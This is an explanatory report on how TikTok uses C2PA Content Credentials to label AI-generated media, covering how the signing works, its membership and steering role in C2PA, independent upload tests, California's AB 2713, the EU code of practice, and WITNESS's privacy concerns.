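# TikTok's work with C2PA, Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative and WITNESS on content provenance

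## How Content Credentials work and how TikTok joined the coalition behind them

Content Credentials are signed records that a camera or software attaches to an image, video or sound file to document its provenance, meaning where it came from and what happened to it afterwards. The technical standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose members include Adobe, Microsoft, Google and the BBC. A separate Adobe-led association, the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI), promotes use of the standard. TikTok joined both in May 2024 and took a seat on C2PA's steering committee in July 2026. It uses the credentials mainly to recognise AI-generated posts and label them as made or altered with AI.

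### From file to signature

DALL-E, an image generator from OpenAI, was already attaching credentials in 2024. When someone generates an image with it, the software also writes a set of statements recording which program produced the image, when it was produced, and that the source was a trained AI model. It also computes a hash of the image, which is a short string of digits that a public formula derives from the file's data. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second image with the same one. The software includes the hash in the statements to tie them to that file.

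The software then gathers the hashes of all the statements into a list, which the standard calls the claim, and signs the claim with a private cryptographic key. Only the holder of that key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The public key is included in a certificate, in which an outside authority attests that the key belongs to a named organisation, in this case OpenAI. The statements, claim and signature together form the manifest, which is normally stored inside the file.

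A program that reads the file works back through these layers. It checks that the certificate comes from an authority it trusts and that the signature matches the claim, then recomputes the hashes of the statements and the picture and compares them with those in the manifest. If anyone has changed the picture or a statement since the signing, one of the comparisons fails. For this reason, Goldman (2024), in *TikTok will automatically label AI-generated posts using Adobe's Content Credentials*, described the system as "tamper-evident". Legitimate editing need not break the record, because an editing program that supports the standard writes a new manifest with its own changes, includes the old one and signs again. A program without such support leaves a mismatch or no manifest at all, which matters for any platform that compresses the videos it receives.

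A valid signature therefore establishes who signed and that the protected data has not changed since. The signer is usually the company behind the tool, and the person who used the tool can stay anonymous. The signature does not establish whether the scene is true. A photographer can stage an event in front of a camera that signs its pictures, and the signature will still be valid. The signature on a genuine photograph from an old war will also be valid if someone posts the photograph with a caption about a new war, because the hash does not cover the caption.

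Anyone can also strip the whole manifest out of a file, which leaves an ordinary file with no sign that it ever had one. A missing credential is therefore no evidence either way. Dana Rao, then Adobe's general counsel, told Goldman that the standard combines signed metadata with watermarking and fingerprinting, which can identify a file from its content after the metadata has gone. Goldman also noted that researchers had recently removed such watermarks easily.

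In the same interview, Rao also said that credentials are for "somebody who says I want to be authenticated" and were never meant to find all the AI-generated content in circulation. This fits somewhat awkwardly with TikTok's use of them to label AI content, because they work best for this when people are not trying to hide anything. A news agency that signs its photographs wants the record to survive, but somebody who passes off a synthetic video as real will pick a tool that writes no credentials or delete the ones it wrote.

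### The coalition and Adobe's initiative

Writers often use the names C2PA and CAI interchangeably, partly because Adobe is prominent in both organisations. The CAI is older, and Adobe has led it since 2019. It recruits companies and publishes free open-source software for reading and writing credentials. By September 2024 it had more than 3,300 members, according to Adobe's *Authenticity in the age of AI*.

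C2PA, which writes the specification, marked its fifth anniversary in February 2026. It is legally housed in the Joint Development Foundation, a non-profit that hosts standards projects. The foundation's membership agreement names C2PA's first steering committee: Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft, the chip companies Arm and Intel, and Truepic, which makes software for verifying images. The founders said that the ability to trace where media comes from had "become critical", and that publishers, creators and consumers needed a way to do so at scale. Two existing efforts, the CAI and Project Origin, supplied requirements. C2PA (2025) describes Project Origin in an introductory slide deck as a pipeline for certifying and tracking the history of news content. With a common specification, one company's software could check a file signed with another's, and the CAI could promote a single standard.

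### May 2024: reading credentials

TikTok announced on 9 May 2024 that it was joining C2PA and the Content Authenticity Initiative. Until then, it had labelled posts made with its own AI effects and, for more than a year, had required creators to label other realistic AI content themselves. *Partnering with our industry to advance AI transparency and literacy* (2024), published by TikTok, reports that about 37 million creators had used the labelling tool since the previous autumn. But an AI image made elsewhere could still go unlabelled if the user who uploaded it didn't disclose its origin. To catch some of these cases, TikTok began that day to read Content Credentials on images and videos and apply the AI label automatically.

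The Business of Fashion pointed out at the time that the scheme needs the maker of the AI tool to write the credential and the distributor to read it. In May 2024 the first group was small. Goldman named OpenAI's DALL-E, several Microsoft image tools and the voice-cloning company Respeecher, with OpenAI's video generator Sora to follow on its public release. TikTok warned that the number of automatic labels might rise only gradually, since its systems have nothing to read in a file without the metadata.

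At the launch, TikTok said support for audio-only content was "coming soon". It also promised to start attaching credentials to TikTok content over the following months, and said they would stay on the file when somebody downloaded it. Adam Presser, the company's head of operations and of trust and safety, repeated the promise about credentials to Goldman. TikTok said anyone would then be able to put a downloaded file into Verify, C2PA's public checking tool, and learn when, where and how its maker had produced or edited it. Other platforms would be able to label the file without further work.

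The promise about downloads was much the larger of the two. A platform that attaches credentials, instead of only reading those from other companies, becomes a signer, and its videos carry a checkable history wherever people repost them. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *A step closer to social media consumers*, published for the occasion, added that credentials can be attached at any stage of a file's life, including when it is shared.

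Adobe wanted TikTok for its reach. Rao welcomed its "vast community of creators and users", and Fortune (2024) carried the argument that those users formed an "essential piece of that chain of trust". The CAI acknowledged that camera makers, news publishers, marketers and creative professionals were adopting the standard but that it had not yet reached ordinary consumers. TikTok had a billion of them, in a year of elections around the world. These are partners' launch-day statements, but the argument holds without their enthusiasm, because a signature does very little for the public if no widely used app checks it.

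TikTok gave a narrower reason. It said that viewers may be confused or misled when they do not know that AI made what they are watching, and that credentials let it instantly recognise such content, which it can then label to give viewers that context. Its announcement did not mention the use Rao had stressed, which was helping people prove that their photographs or videos are genuine. TikTok also released media literacy videos, some developed with guidance from the human rights organisation WITNESS, because it said labels can confuse people who lack context.

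### July 2026: a seat on the steering committee

TikTok entered C2PA as a general member. Several of its peers went straight onto the steering committee in the same year, and by September 2024 it included Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, according to Adobe. TikTok followed two years later, announcing its seat on 10 July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). C2PA's own release on 27 July described the change as an upgrade from general membership, though the News International headline could leave the impression that TikTok was only then joining the coalition.

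C2PA's chair, Clement Wolf, said in its release (C2PA, 2026) that TikTok had applied the standard early and on a large scale, and that bringing that knowledge to the committee would "help accelerate our collective work". TikTok said in its announcement, carried by ChannelX (2026), that it aimed to help drive adoption of the technology across its industry.

General members may take part in every working group, where members draft the technical text, so TikTok could already argue there over how the standard should treat video platforms. TikTok's policy page, *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content*, mentions its support for these groups. General members have no seat on the committee that governs the project, admits new members and approves the formation of working groups. Under the October 2025 version of the charter, in the Joint Development Foundation's *Background and Membership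 Agreement Package Instructions* (2025), the committee also approves final deliverables, including the published specifications, and may adopt policies that bind every member.

Each steering member has one vote. The committee tries to decide by consensus and, failing that, needs a three-quarters majority. C2PA's *Membership* page lists eleven steering members in late 2026: Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the advertising group Publicis, Sony, TikTok and Truepic. If all eleven vote, nine have to agree. TikTok would need two allies to block a decision and eight to pass one, so it has real influence but is far from controlling the committee. At least two other members, Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, also run very large video platforms, and their interests on questions about uploads may well be similar to TikTok's.

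Companies can apply for general membership in C2PA, but they need an invitation to join its steering committee, which is a bigger obstacle than the fee. C2PA gave the 2025 price of membership as $27,000 for steering members and $5,000 for general members, on top of the Linux Foundation membership that both levels require. Steering seats are not permanent. Arm and Intel both sat on the first committee, but Arm is now a general member and Intel is a contributor, the free level, which gives access only to selected working groups.

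The seat also does not oblige TikTok to do anything with the standard on its own platform. An earlier version of the charter, from the Joint Development Foundation, explicitly did not require members to announce or market any product based on the project. Membership is therefore weak evidence of what TikTok does in practice, and the 2024 promises are a better test.

### What became of the 2024 promises

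TikTok joined C2PA and the Content Authenticity Initiative and started reading Content Credentials on images and videos. It was still doing so in November 2025, according to TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025).

No public record shows whether TikTok ever delivered the audio-only support it promised for "soon". The November 2025 update covers labelling in some detail but does not mention audio-only content.

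TikTok's statements are not quite consistent about whether it already attaches credentials. In the November 2025 update, the company wrote that it would "continue" adding them to AI-generated content made on TikTok, which implies that it had already begun. On its undated policy page, the company writes only that it is "working to attach" them, though that wording may be older than the update. TikTok (2026) repeated the claim the following March in the same words as the November update, so the repetition adds little.

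Even on the more favourable reading, the scope is narrower than the original promise suggested. In 2024 TikTok spoke of attaching credentials to "TikTok content", but by late 2025 it mentioned only AI-generated content made with its own tools. TikTok also did not say in the update whether the credential remains after a download, which was the point of the promise, and only tests on actual files can settle that. By its own account, TikTok has kept part of this promise, but its announcements do not establish that it has kept the rest.

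At a safety event in London in November 2026, TikTok launched a public web page where anyone can upload an image or video, without an account, to find out whether TikTok's AI features generated or edited it. The tool looks for TikTok's own digital watermark, according to *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). It may work on copies that have lost their metadata. The 2024 plan, by contrast, was for a record that any C2PA-compatible program could read, with details of when, where and how somebody made the file. The new page only checks for the use of TikTok's own AI tools, and users have to trust TikTok's answer.

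### What the label counts measure

The most prominent evidence for the scale of TikTok's effort is the number of posts it has labelled as AI-generated. TikTok reported over 1.3 billion labelled videos in November 2025. By July 2026 the figure was over 3 billion, an increase of about 1.7 billion in less than eight months, or roughly seven million a day. C2PA repeated the later figure in its release about the steering seat, right after describing how TikTok had implemented the standard.

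Neither figure shows how much credentials contributed. The 1.3 billion combines creators' own labels, detection models (classifiers that estimate from the content alone whether AI made it) and Content Credentials. For the 3 billion, C2PA listed credentials, invisible watermarking (signals hidden in the picture or sound), creator education and labelling tools. Watermarking was new to the list, since TikTok had only announced it in November 2025. The list omitted detection models, although nothing suggests that TikTok had stopped using them. The two totals may therefore not count the same things, and the growth between them could reflect more AI content, a new method or creators labelling more diligently as easily as wider use of credentials.

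Users have posted more than 5 billion videos using TikTok's own AI features, company spokespeople said in November 2026, according to Libertad Digital's *TikTok lanza una herramienta abierta para detectar contenidos creados con inteligencia artificial* (2026). Gestión's *TikTok presenta herramienta para verificar si un contenido está hecho con IA* (2026) has the same figure. TikTok can label these videos without a credential because it knows that its own software made them. They could account for a large part of the 3 billion, and the share that depended on another company's credentials could be quite small. The figures cannot prove this because they are four months apart and TikTok may not count every video made with an AI feature as AI-generated content.

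The totals also don't show what share of AI-generated videos TikTok labels. Three billion labels would be an impressive result if TikTok had received 3.5 billion such videos, but a poor one if it had received 30 billion. The published totals are not broken down by method either, though a breakdown would at least show how many labels came from Content Credentials. TikTok probably has most of the data for one. During 2025 it began showing viewers whether a label came from its detection systems, the creator or a TikTok AI tool, so it must record the reason for at least those labels.

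## What happens to Content Credentials when a file is uploaded to TikTok

TikTok's published totals don't show how many of its AI labels come from Content Credentials. Outsiders can investigate by uploading files whose credentials they have already checked and watching what TikTok does with them. Journalists and researchers ran several such tests between October 2025 and September 2026.

The simplest test was The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), which used a single video. Reporters made the clip with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that the file carried Content Credentials. The credentials named Sora, listed OpenAI as the issuer and marked the clip as AI-generated. The reporters then posted it to eight social platforms, including TikTok, with the default posting settings.

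A distributor, meaning a platform that receives media made elsewhere and shows it to an audience, can do four things with such a clip:

- read the credentials when the file arrives
- show viewers an AI label based on them
- keep the credentials, so that viewers and other programs can inspect them
- add credentials of its own to the copies that people download and repost.

A platform can read a file's manifest and label the clip as AI-generated without keeping the manifest. Its viewers then learn that AI made the clip, but they cannot check the signature behind the label, and the next platform to receive a copy has no manifest to read.

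### The Sora clip

None of the eight platforms kept the clip's credentials or gave users a way to see them. Only YouTube disclosed anything. It added the words "Altered or synthetic content" to the video's description, which viewers must click to see and which does not mention AI. TikTok showed the clip without a label, although it had begun reading credentials to label such files about seventeen months earlier.

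TikTok may have failed to read the manifest, or it may have read it and displayed nothing. Nobody outside the company can tell which. That month, Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, that many platforms read C2PA data but that it is "sometimes used for internal purposes and not displayed to users". He expected more platforms to display the data in the coming months. Under TikTok's policy, according to *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), the company may automatically label a file that has credentials, which is not a commitment to label every such file.

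TikTok did not respond to the Post. Google, which owns YouTube, said adoption of the standard "will take time". Andrew Jenks, then C2PA's executive chair, said users must have access to information about how content was made. One upload per platform cannot establish a failure rate, but it shows that a file with intact credentials from a major AI company could be posted on TikTok without any notice to viewers.

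### How a platform loses the manifest

A video platform usually re-encodes each upload into versions of different size and quality, so that a phone on a slow connection can load a smaller one. This changes the data, even if viewers notice no difference, so the Sora clip's manifest no longer matches it. The conversion software may also drop the manifest. C2PA describes this in its *Implementation Guidance* as a common problem on social media.

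TikTok can still label a clip that it re-encodes, because it can read the manifest before it converts the file. To keep the clip's history as well, it can sign a new manifest for each converted version that includes OpenAI's manifest, as an editing program does. But signing takes computing time, and C2PA advises companies to do it as rarely as possible, which is awkward for a platform that makes several versions of every upload.

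A platform can also store the manifest outside the file, in an online database, and C2PA's guidance describes two ways to find it again. An invisible watermark can carry an identifier for the manifest's database entry. If there is no watermark, software can compute a fingerprint from the content and search the database for it. Fingerprint searches usually find near matches, so C2PA recommends that a person check the result.

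The guidance advises against removing a manifest completely unless a link to an external copy replaces it. It is not binding, but it gives platforms documented ways to convert a video without losing its history. The eight platforms in the Post's test could probably have preserved the Sora clip's credentials if they had built the systems to do so.

### Indicator's two audits

Indicator ran a much larger test and published the results in the same month as the Post's. Over three weeks, it made 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about 33%. Pinterest was the best at labelling AI images but labelled only 55%, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. TikTok labelled the content that Indicator had made with TikTok's in-app tool and none of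 the other AI videos.

TikTok doesn't need credentials to recognise its own tool's output, so the result suggests that credentials from other companies contributed little or nothing to the labels viewers saw at the time. It does not prove that TikTok ignored those credentials, because some generators don't add credentials to their files.

TikTok, Meta and Pinterest declined to comment on the record. In background replies, they did not dispute the findings and said labelling was a work in progress that would improve. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI did not answer. Hany Farid, a professor at UC Berkeley and co-founder of a deepfake detection company, concluded that disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms".

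In March 2026 Indicator posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos to the same five platforms, this time using only tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Whether a post was labelled depended on the tool and the platform, but also on the device Indicator uploaded it from, so a file may sometimes lose its credentials before it reaches the platform.

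On files from outside tools, TikTok apparently went from labelling none to labelling about a third in five months. Indicator also reported that every platform except Instagram had labelled a larger share than in October. But the two audits are not fully comparable, because the first sample included content from TikTok's own tool and the second had none. Google had also begun to write credentials more consistently between the audits, so TikTok could have labelled more of Google's files in March without changing anything itself.

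### Generators that write no credentials, platforms that ignore them

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which maintains metadata standards for the news industry, used the March results to distinguish failures by the generators from failures by the platforms.

Meta's image generator, Meta AI, wrote no C2PA manifest, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. It instead used Digital Source Type, a field in ordinary photo metadata, to record that AI had made the image. Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, and IPTC concluded that those three platforms do not examine the field. Meta and TikTok share the blame, since Meta used a recognised standard but not the one TikTok had promised to read.

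OpenAI and Google put the same field inside a C2PA manifest but use different versions of the specification, so a platform that can read one may miss the other. Pinterest detected OpenAI's credentials but not Google's. LinkedIn recognised everything from both companies but nothing from Meta.

If each of the three companies' tools supplied about a third of the files, LinkedIn's 67% is roughly the most that a platform could achieve by reading Content Credentials alone. TikTok's score of about a third would then mean that it labelled only around half of the files whose credentials LinkedIn read. Meta's missing manifests cannot explain that shortfall, which must come from TikTok's handling of the files or from something that happened during the upload.

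IPTC recommends that AI companies write the information in both ordinary metadata and a C2PA manifest, to give it the best chance of reaching viewers. Its managing director, Brendan Quinn, said the platforms "have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow" but lack the will to prioritise it, and LinkedIn's performance gives his claim some support.

### A later test, with downloads

A more recent test also covered what happens when a file leaves the platform. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) used ten AI tools to generate 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. On 21 September 2026 they uploaded them all to Instagram, TikTok and X, and the videos also to YouTube. They checked for automatic labels 24 hours later.

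| Platform | Files labelled | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 82% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 59% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 41% |

TikTok's 59% may not be a further improvement on the one third Indicator found, because the mix of tools was different again. The sample is also small enough that two or three files could change the percentage considerably, and all the uploads to each platform came from a single account.

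Eleven of the files came from tools that write verifiable Content Credentials, and TikTok labelled seven of these. Two of the seven were from CapCut, TikTok's sister app, so TikTok may not have needed the credentials to recognise them. TikTok also labelled three of the six files from tools that write no Content Credentials, including an image from Meta AI, whose output it had not labelled in March. It may have started to read ordinary metadata by then, or its detection models may have flagged the content.

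TikTok labelled neither of the two OpenAI files, although OpenAI's tools write credentials and both Instagram and X applied labels. Eleven months after the Post's test, a video like the Sora clip could still appear on TikTok without a notice. This may not be entirely TikTok's fault, because OpenAI may have changed something in its files. YouTube had labelled all of OpenAI's content in Indicator's March audit but missed the OpenAI video in September. Still, the gap is hard to excuse, because OpenAI was among the first companies whose credentials TikTok could read in 2024, and the two now sit on the same steering committee.

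Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded their posts and found that most of the original provenance signals had disappeared, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools could still detect. TikTok was the only platform that consistently added its own signals. When it had applied an AI label to a post, the downloaded file recorded the label both in ordinary metadata and in C2PA data that the public Verify tool could read. Only some YouTube downloads had C2PA data.

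This is good evidence that TikTok now keeps at least part of its 2024 promise about downloads. Its own announcements had left it unclear whether it did. TikTok did better here than the other three platforms. However, a record of TikTok's label is a poor substitute for the original history. OpenAI's manifest on the Sora clip named the company and the tool, and anyone could check OpenAI's signature. After a download from TikTok, a viewer would usually have to rely on TikTok's claim that AI made the file. If TikTok had failed to label a clip, the downloaded file would probably have no Content Credentials at all.

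### What California will require

California will make much of this work compulsory from 1 January 2027. The state added duties for large platforms to its AI Transparency Act in 2025 and rewrote them in AB 2713, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. The duties apply to social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and to search engines with more than two million monthly users, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713 (Wicks)* (2026). TikTok has far more users than that.

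The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), requires a platform to detect whether content carries provenance data. The platform must clearly show users whether this data identifies the content as captured by a camera or other device, or as generated or substantially altered by AI, and must name the device or AI system. It must let users inspect the data on the platform, through a link to another site or by downloading it. It also may not knowingly strip the data, or a digital signature, from content that people upload to, view on or download from the platform, "to the extent technically feasible".

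For the Sora clip, TikTok would have to find OpenAI's manifest, tell viewers that Sora generated the video, let them inspect the record and avoid knowingly removing it. A label that identified the clip only as AI-generated would not be enough.

The ban on stripping provenance data from downloads is new. In the 2025 version of the law, a platform could also meet the inspection duty by letting users download the content with its provenance data. Copyright owners privately objected that this would encourage piracy, so the final law lets platforms offer a download of the data alone.

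The platform duties cover reading, labelling and keeping credentials, but not adding them to files that arrive without any. TikTok has separate obligations as a maker of AI tools. Companies whose generators are publicly accessible in California must embed hidden disclosures in the output and offer a free tool for checking it. A second law signed the same day extended these rules to smaller generators, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The public checking page that Hutchinson described resembles such a tool, but it would not satisfy the platform duties for the Sora clip, which came from another company's generator.

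The law's effect will depend partly on the words "knowingly" and "technically feasible". A platform might argue that re-encoding removes manifests automatically and that preserving them at its scale is impractical. C2PA's published methods would make that argument harder to defend, particularly for a member of its steering committee.

The law also does not mention C2PA by name. It covers provenance data that follows any widely adopted specification from an established standards body, which could well include the IPTC metadata that Meta AI writes. If it does, a platform that reads only Content Credentials will not comply. The civil penalty is $5,000 per violation, according to CalMatters (2026). EU law is looser on this point. Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that it lists prominent labels among the measures a large platform can take against systemic risks, but does not require them.

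## WITNESS as adviser to TikTok and critic within C2PA

WITNESS, which advised TikTok on its media literacy videos in 2024, has spent more than three decades helping people use video in human rights work. TikTok mostly uses provenance records to find AI-generated posts, while WITNESS often wants them to help people whose genuine videos may not be believed. WITNESS (2022) gave the example of a human rights defender who films a war crime with a camera that supports Content Credentials, which lets others check signs that the footage is raw and unedited. But the same record can endanger the defender if it reveals their identity.

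### What TikTok and WITNESS did together

When TikTok joined C2PA in May 2024, it also announced a campaign about AI labels and potentially misleading AI content, including videos it had developed "with expert guidance from WITNESS". TikTok did not say how many videos these were or describe the guidance, but it did say it planned 12 videos that year with MediaWise, a media literacy programme at the Poynter Institute. On its undated policy page, TikTok names both organisations as guides for campaigns that teach users to spot and label AI content.

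Neither organisation has published anything further about their direct relationship, including a list of the finished videos, any funding arrangement or an evaluation of whether the series helped viewers. A second copy of the announcement, with the same date, leaves out both WITNESS and the sentence about the 12 MediaWise videos. The reason for these omissions is not public.

TikTok has since spent more on AI literacy, apparently with other partners. In November 2025 it set up a $2 million fund that supported 20 nonprofits (Ngugi, 2026, *TikTok Pledges $200,000 for AI Literacy in Sub-Saharan Africa*). Nepali Times' *TikTok AI literacy* reports that the total later passed $4 million and that the resulting material drew more than 200 million views. TikTok worked with the National Association for Media Literacy Education and the researcher Henry Ajder on a July 2026 guide to recognising AI content,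 The News International reported. None of these reports mentions WITNESS, though they name only some of the partners. The view count is also weak evidence of whether people understood AI labels better afterwards.

Sam Gregory, executive director of WITNESS, which advised on the videos, told ABC News on launch day that measures such as the labels were "a form of harm reduction" and not a complete solution (*TikTok to automatically label AI-generated content*). He expected deceptive users to find a way around them and most other people to accept them, provided they did not compromise privacy or the ability to create. Gregory also wanted AI companies to offer tools for recognising their own output. TikTok's public checking page, which does roughly this for its AI features, arrived two and a half years later.

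In February 2023, TikTok, Adobe and WITNESS were among the ten launch partners of a voluntary framework for makers and distributors of synthetic media, according to Partnership on AI's *Industry Leaders and Advocates Launch Framework for Responsible Use of AI-Generated Media*. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, wrote the framework in consultation with more than 50 organisations (MIT Technology Review, 2023). WITNESS took part from the start and raised the concerns of communities at risk, according to its *Building Human Rights Oriented Guidelines for Synthetic Media* (2023).

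In Partnership on AI's case study *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*, TikTok says that the framework supplied examples of harmful uses and that it responded to the framework's advice on disclosure. The resulting policy included the switch that creators use to label their own AI content. TikTok found it hard to decide how much AI editing should require disclosure. WITNESS may have influenced TikTok's labels through the framework before it advised on the videos, but the case study does not separate WITNESS's contribution from that of the other organisations.

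### WITNESS inside the coalition

WITNESS's role in C2PA is much better documented than its role as an adviser to TikTok. It contributed to the Content Authenticity Initiative's white paper setting out its approach, and joined C2PA when the coalition formed in 2021. *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory, 2025) describes how WITNESS first helped write C2PA's guiding principles, which call for privacy protection, attention to users worldwide and a review of how people might misuse the specifications. When a proposed feature threatened privacy, WITNESS could then cite a principle that the other members had already accepted.

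WITNESS also pushed for a Threats and Harms Task Force, which it now co-chairs. The task force looks for security weaknesses in the standard and ways people could use it to hurt others. WITNESS leads the work on harms and has held consultations in Nairobi, Bogotá, São Paulo and Bangkok. The assessment lists 38 potential harms in four categories: denial of consequential services, infringement of human rights, erosion of social and democratic structures, and physical or psychological harm. For each harm, it proposes action, which may be a change to the specifications, advice to companies or a non-technical response.

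In 2025 Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory thought it too early to tell whether members would give the proposed safeguards priority over commercial pressures. They also worry that companies could ignore the guidance documents, which are not binding and contain much of the privacy advice, or, worse, that the documents could be "used to suggest that human rights concerns have already been addressed".

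WITNESS therefore proposed a body to examine uses of the standard that pass C2PA's technical checks but break the law or violate human rights. The body would be independent of C2PA, the companies using the standard and the authorities that issue certificates, and could recommend penalties, including revoking a company's certificate. The proposal was still at the concept stage in June 2025.

WITNESS has no seat on the steering committee. If C2PA takes up the proposal, the committee would presumably have to approve it, so TikTok would be voting on a proposed body that could judge TikTok's use of the standard.

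### The filmmaker's name

The privacy worries are most concrete in WITNESS's report *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, launched in Geneva in July 2026. It uses seven scenarios to explore how credentials could reveal identities or support surveillance, according to WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design*. The scenarios are invented, so they show what the technology permits but not how often these things happen.

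Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes an example about a documentary filmmaker. Her distribution partners require software that writes Content Credentials. During installation, she enters her name, email address and country. By default, the software adds her account details to every file she exports, using an extension to the standard that identifies creators. She could switch this off, but the option is in an advanced settings panel that she has never opened.

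Near the end of production she films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition. She sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation abroad, not knowing that the file contains her name.

The scenario ends there, but the press freedom organisation could easily post the clip on TikTok without checking the manifest. If TikTok then displayed the full record, the managers could read her name beside the video. Keeping the record in the file without displaying it would be only slightly safer, because anyone who downloaded the clip could read it with a public checking tool.

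If TikTok dropped the manifest, as it did with most original credentials in the tests, it would unintentionally give her partial protection, because viewers would not see her name. They would also lose evidence that the footage is genuine. TikTok might still have her name if it had stored what it read, and a government could demand it.

TikTok could do better by checking provenance data for personal details before publication, warning the uploader and offering to remove them. California's coming ban on stripping provenance data is another reason to do this, because protecting someone by deleting the whole manifest will become legally risky.

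Checking a credential can also expose information about viewers. The program they use may contact an outside server, which can record their IP address, approximate location and the file being checked. If a platform checked the file and showed viewers the result, they would not need to contact that server, although the platform could keep a similar log.

### What the technical replies can fix

C2PA's standard allows a program to redact one statement and keep the others. Under C2PA's implementation guidance, the program records the redaction in a new manifest. TikTok or the press freedom organisation could remove the filmmaker's name this way while keeping the clip's history. A program can also encrypt sensitive details, such as information about the camera.

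C2PA acknowledges in its harms assessment that a platform may recover a redacted name if it restores lost credentials from a stored manifest that is older than the redaction. The methods that make credentials survive re-encoding therefore also make personal data harder to remove. Anyone who redacts a manifest would also need to remove the data from stored copies.

Another reply is that identity fields are optional. C2PA describes the whole standard as opt-in, and its user experience guidance recommends getting the creator's consent before software collects data. The field was optional in the filmmaker's software too, but the default setting exposed her. Asking for her consent first, as the guidance recommends, would have helped. Her case illustrates WITNESS's doubts about guidance that companies are free to ignore.

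Making identity fields optional also does not stop a government from requiring them. The WITNESS report describes a law that requires journalists to register with a national authority before their work can carry verified credentials. The government would not have to change the standard, because the standard permits mandatory identity fields for legitimate uses.

The signature can also identify someone if the certificate belongs to a person or a particular device. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) compares four ways to reduce this risk.

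| Method | Can viewers link files to one signer? | Can the certificate's issuer trace the signer? | Does it fit the current standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-issued certificate under a pseudonym | Yes | No outside issuer | Yes |
| New certificate for each file | No | Yes | Yes |
| BBS signatures | No | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | No | Partly |

An artist could sign under a pseudonym and publish the matching certificate on a website, so that people could check that several works came from the same artist without learning the artist's name. But nobody else vouches for such a certificate. Since version 2.0 of the standard, a signer's claims count as trusted only if its certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list, so a platform might well treat the artist's signature as worthless. C2PA admits that the list may create barriers for individuals and small organisations.

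Google's Pixel 10 phone uses a new certificate for each picture, so viewers cannot link two pictures by their certificates. The authority that issued the certificates can still recognise each one, and a government might compel it to reveal what it knows.

The other two methods would also protect the signer from the issuer. With BBS signatures, a photographer could prove that she belongs to a news agency without revealing which member she is. A zero-knowledge proof could show mathematically that a trusted authority had issued a valid certificate, without disclosing the certificate. Paquin built prototypes of both, but C2PA would have to change its standard to support BBS signatures, and existing verification software cannot read the zero-knowledge version.

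None of the four would have removed the filmmaker's name, because her software put it in a separate identity field. They are more relevant to people whose signatures could identify them. In another WITNESS scenario, a human rights organisation removes its staff's names from footage of a conflict, but the tool's signature matches the one in the organisation's public archive. Few people in the region use that tool, so a hostile government can work out who filmed it. A zero-knowledge proof might hide the signature, but it would help only if nothing else in the manifest identified the tool.

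### Europe's code for marking AI content

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply. WITNESS took part in both working groups that drafted it.

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) asks signatories to mark most images, video and audio with at least signed metadata and an invisible watermark. The metadata must record whether AI generated or manipulated the content. The code encourages but does not require companies to add the name of the AI system, its provider, the time and the type of edit.

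WITNESS (2026) called the code real progress but objected that it "makes the most important part optional". It wants a mandatory record of where content came from and what changed, with privacy protections, because viewers learn little from a bare AI flag. It also wants firmer rules for models that anyone can download and run, public reporting, and independent oversight. Santos and Castellanos (2026), in *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Are Now In Effect*, add that an exemption for personal, non-professional use covers many of the privately made deepfakes that go viral, which they think leaves platforms to deal with them.

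The code does little to make platforms accept that burden, since it only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata marks. Google, Meta and Microsoft have signed, but TikTok, its parent company ByteDance and Adobe are not on the list of 266 signatories that the European Commission (2026) updated on 18 November. Their absence does not show that any of them is breaking the law. Article 50 binds AI providers whether or not they sign, and the Commission says that non-signatories must show by other means that their measures are adequate. For TikTok, the obligation applies to its own AI tools.

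### Mandatory provenance and the right to remain unverified

WITNESS also wrote in its assessment of the code that the "right to remain unverified matters as much as the ability to verify". This is largely compatible with its demand for mandatory provenance, because the marking duty falls on companies whose AI systems generate or manipulate content. A person who films a protest with an ordinary camera has no duty under Article 50 to attach anything.

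The conflict returns if the filmmaker uses AI to protect the workers by replacing their faces with synthetic ones. The Commission's guidelines exempt "standard editing" but not "substantial semantic alteration", a distinction that Santos and Castellanos consider subjective. This edit would probably count as substantial semantic alteration. Mandatory provenance would then attach a record to footage whose maker may need to stay anonymous.

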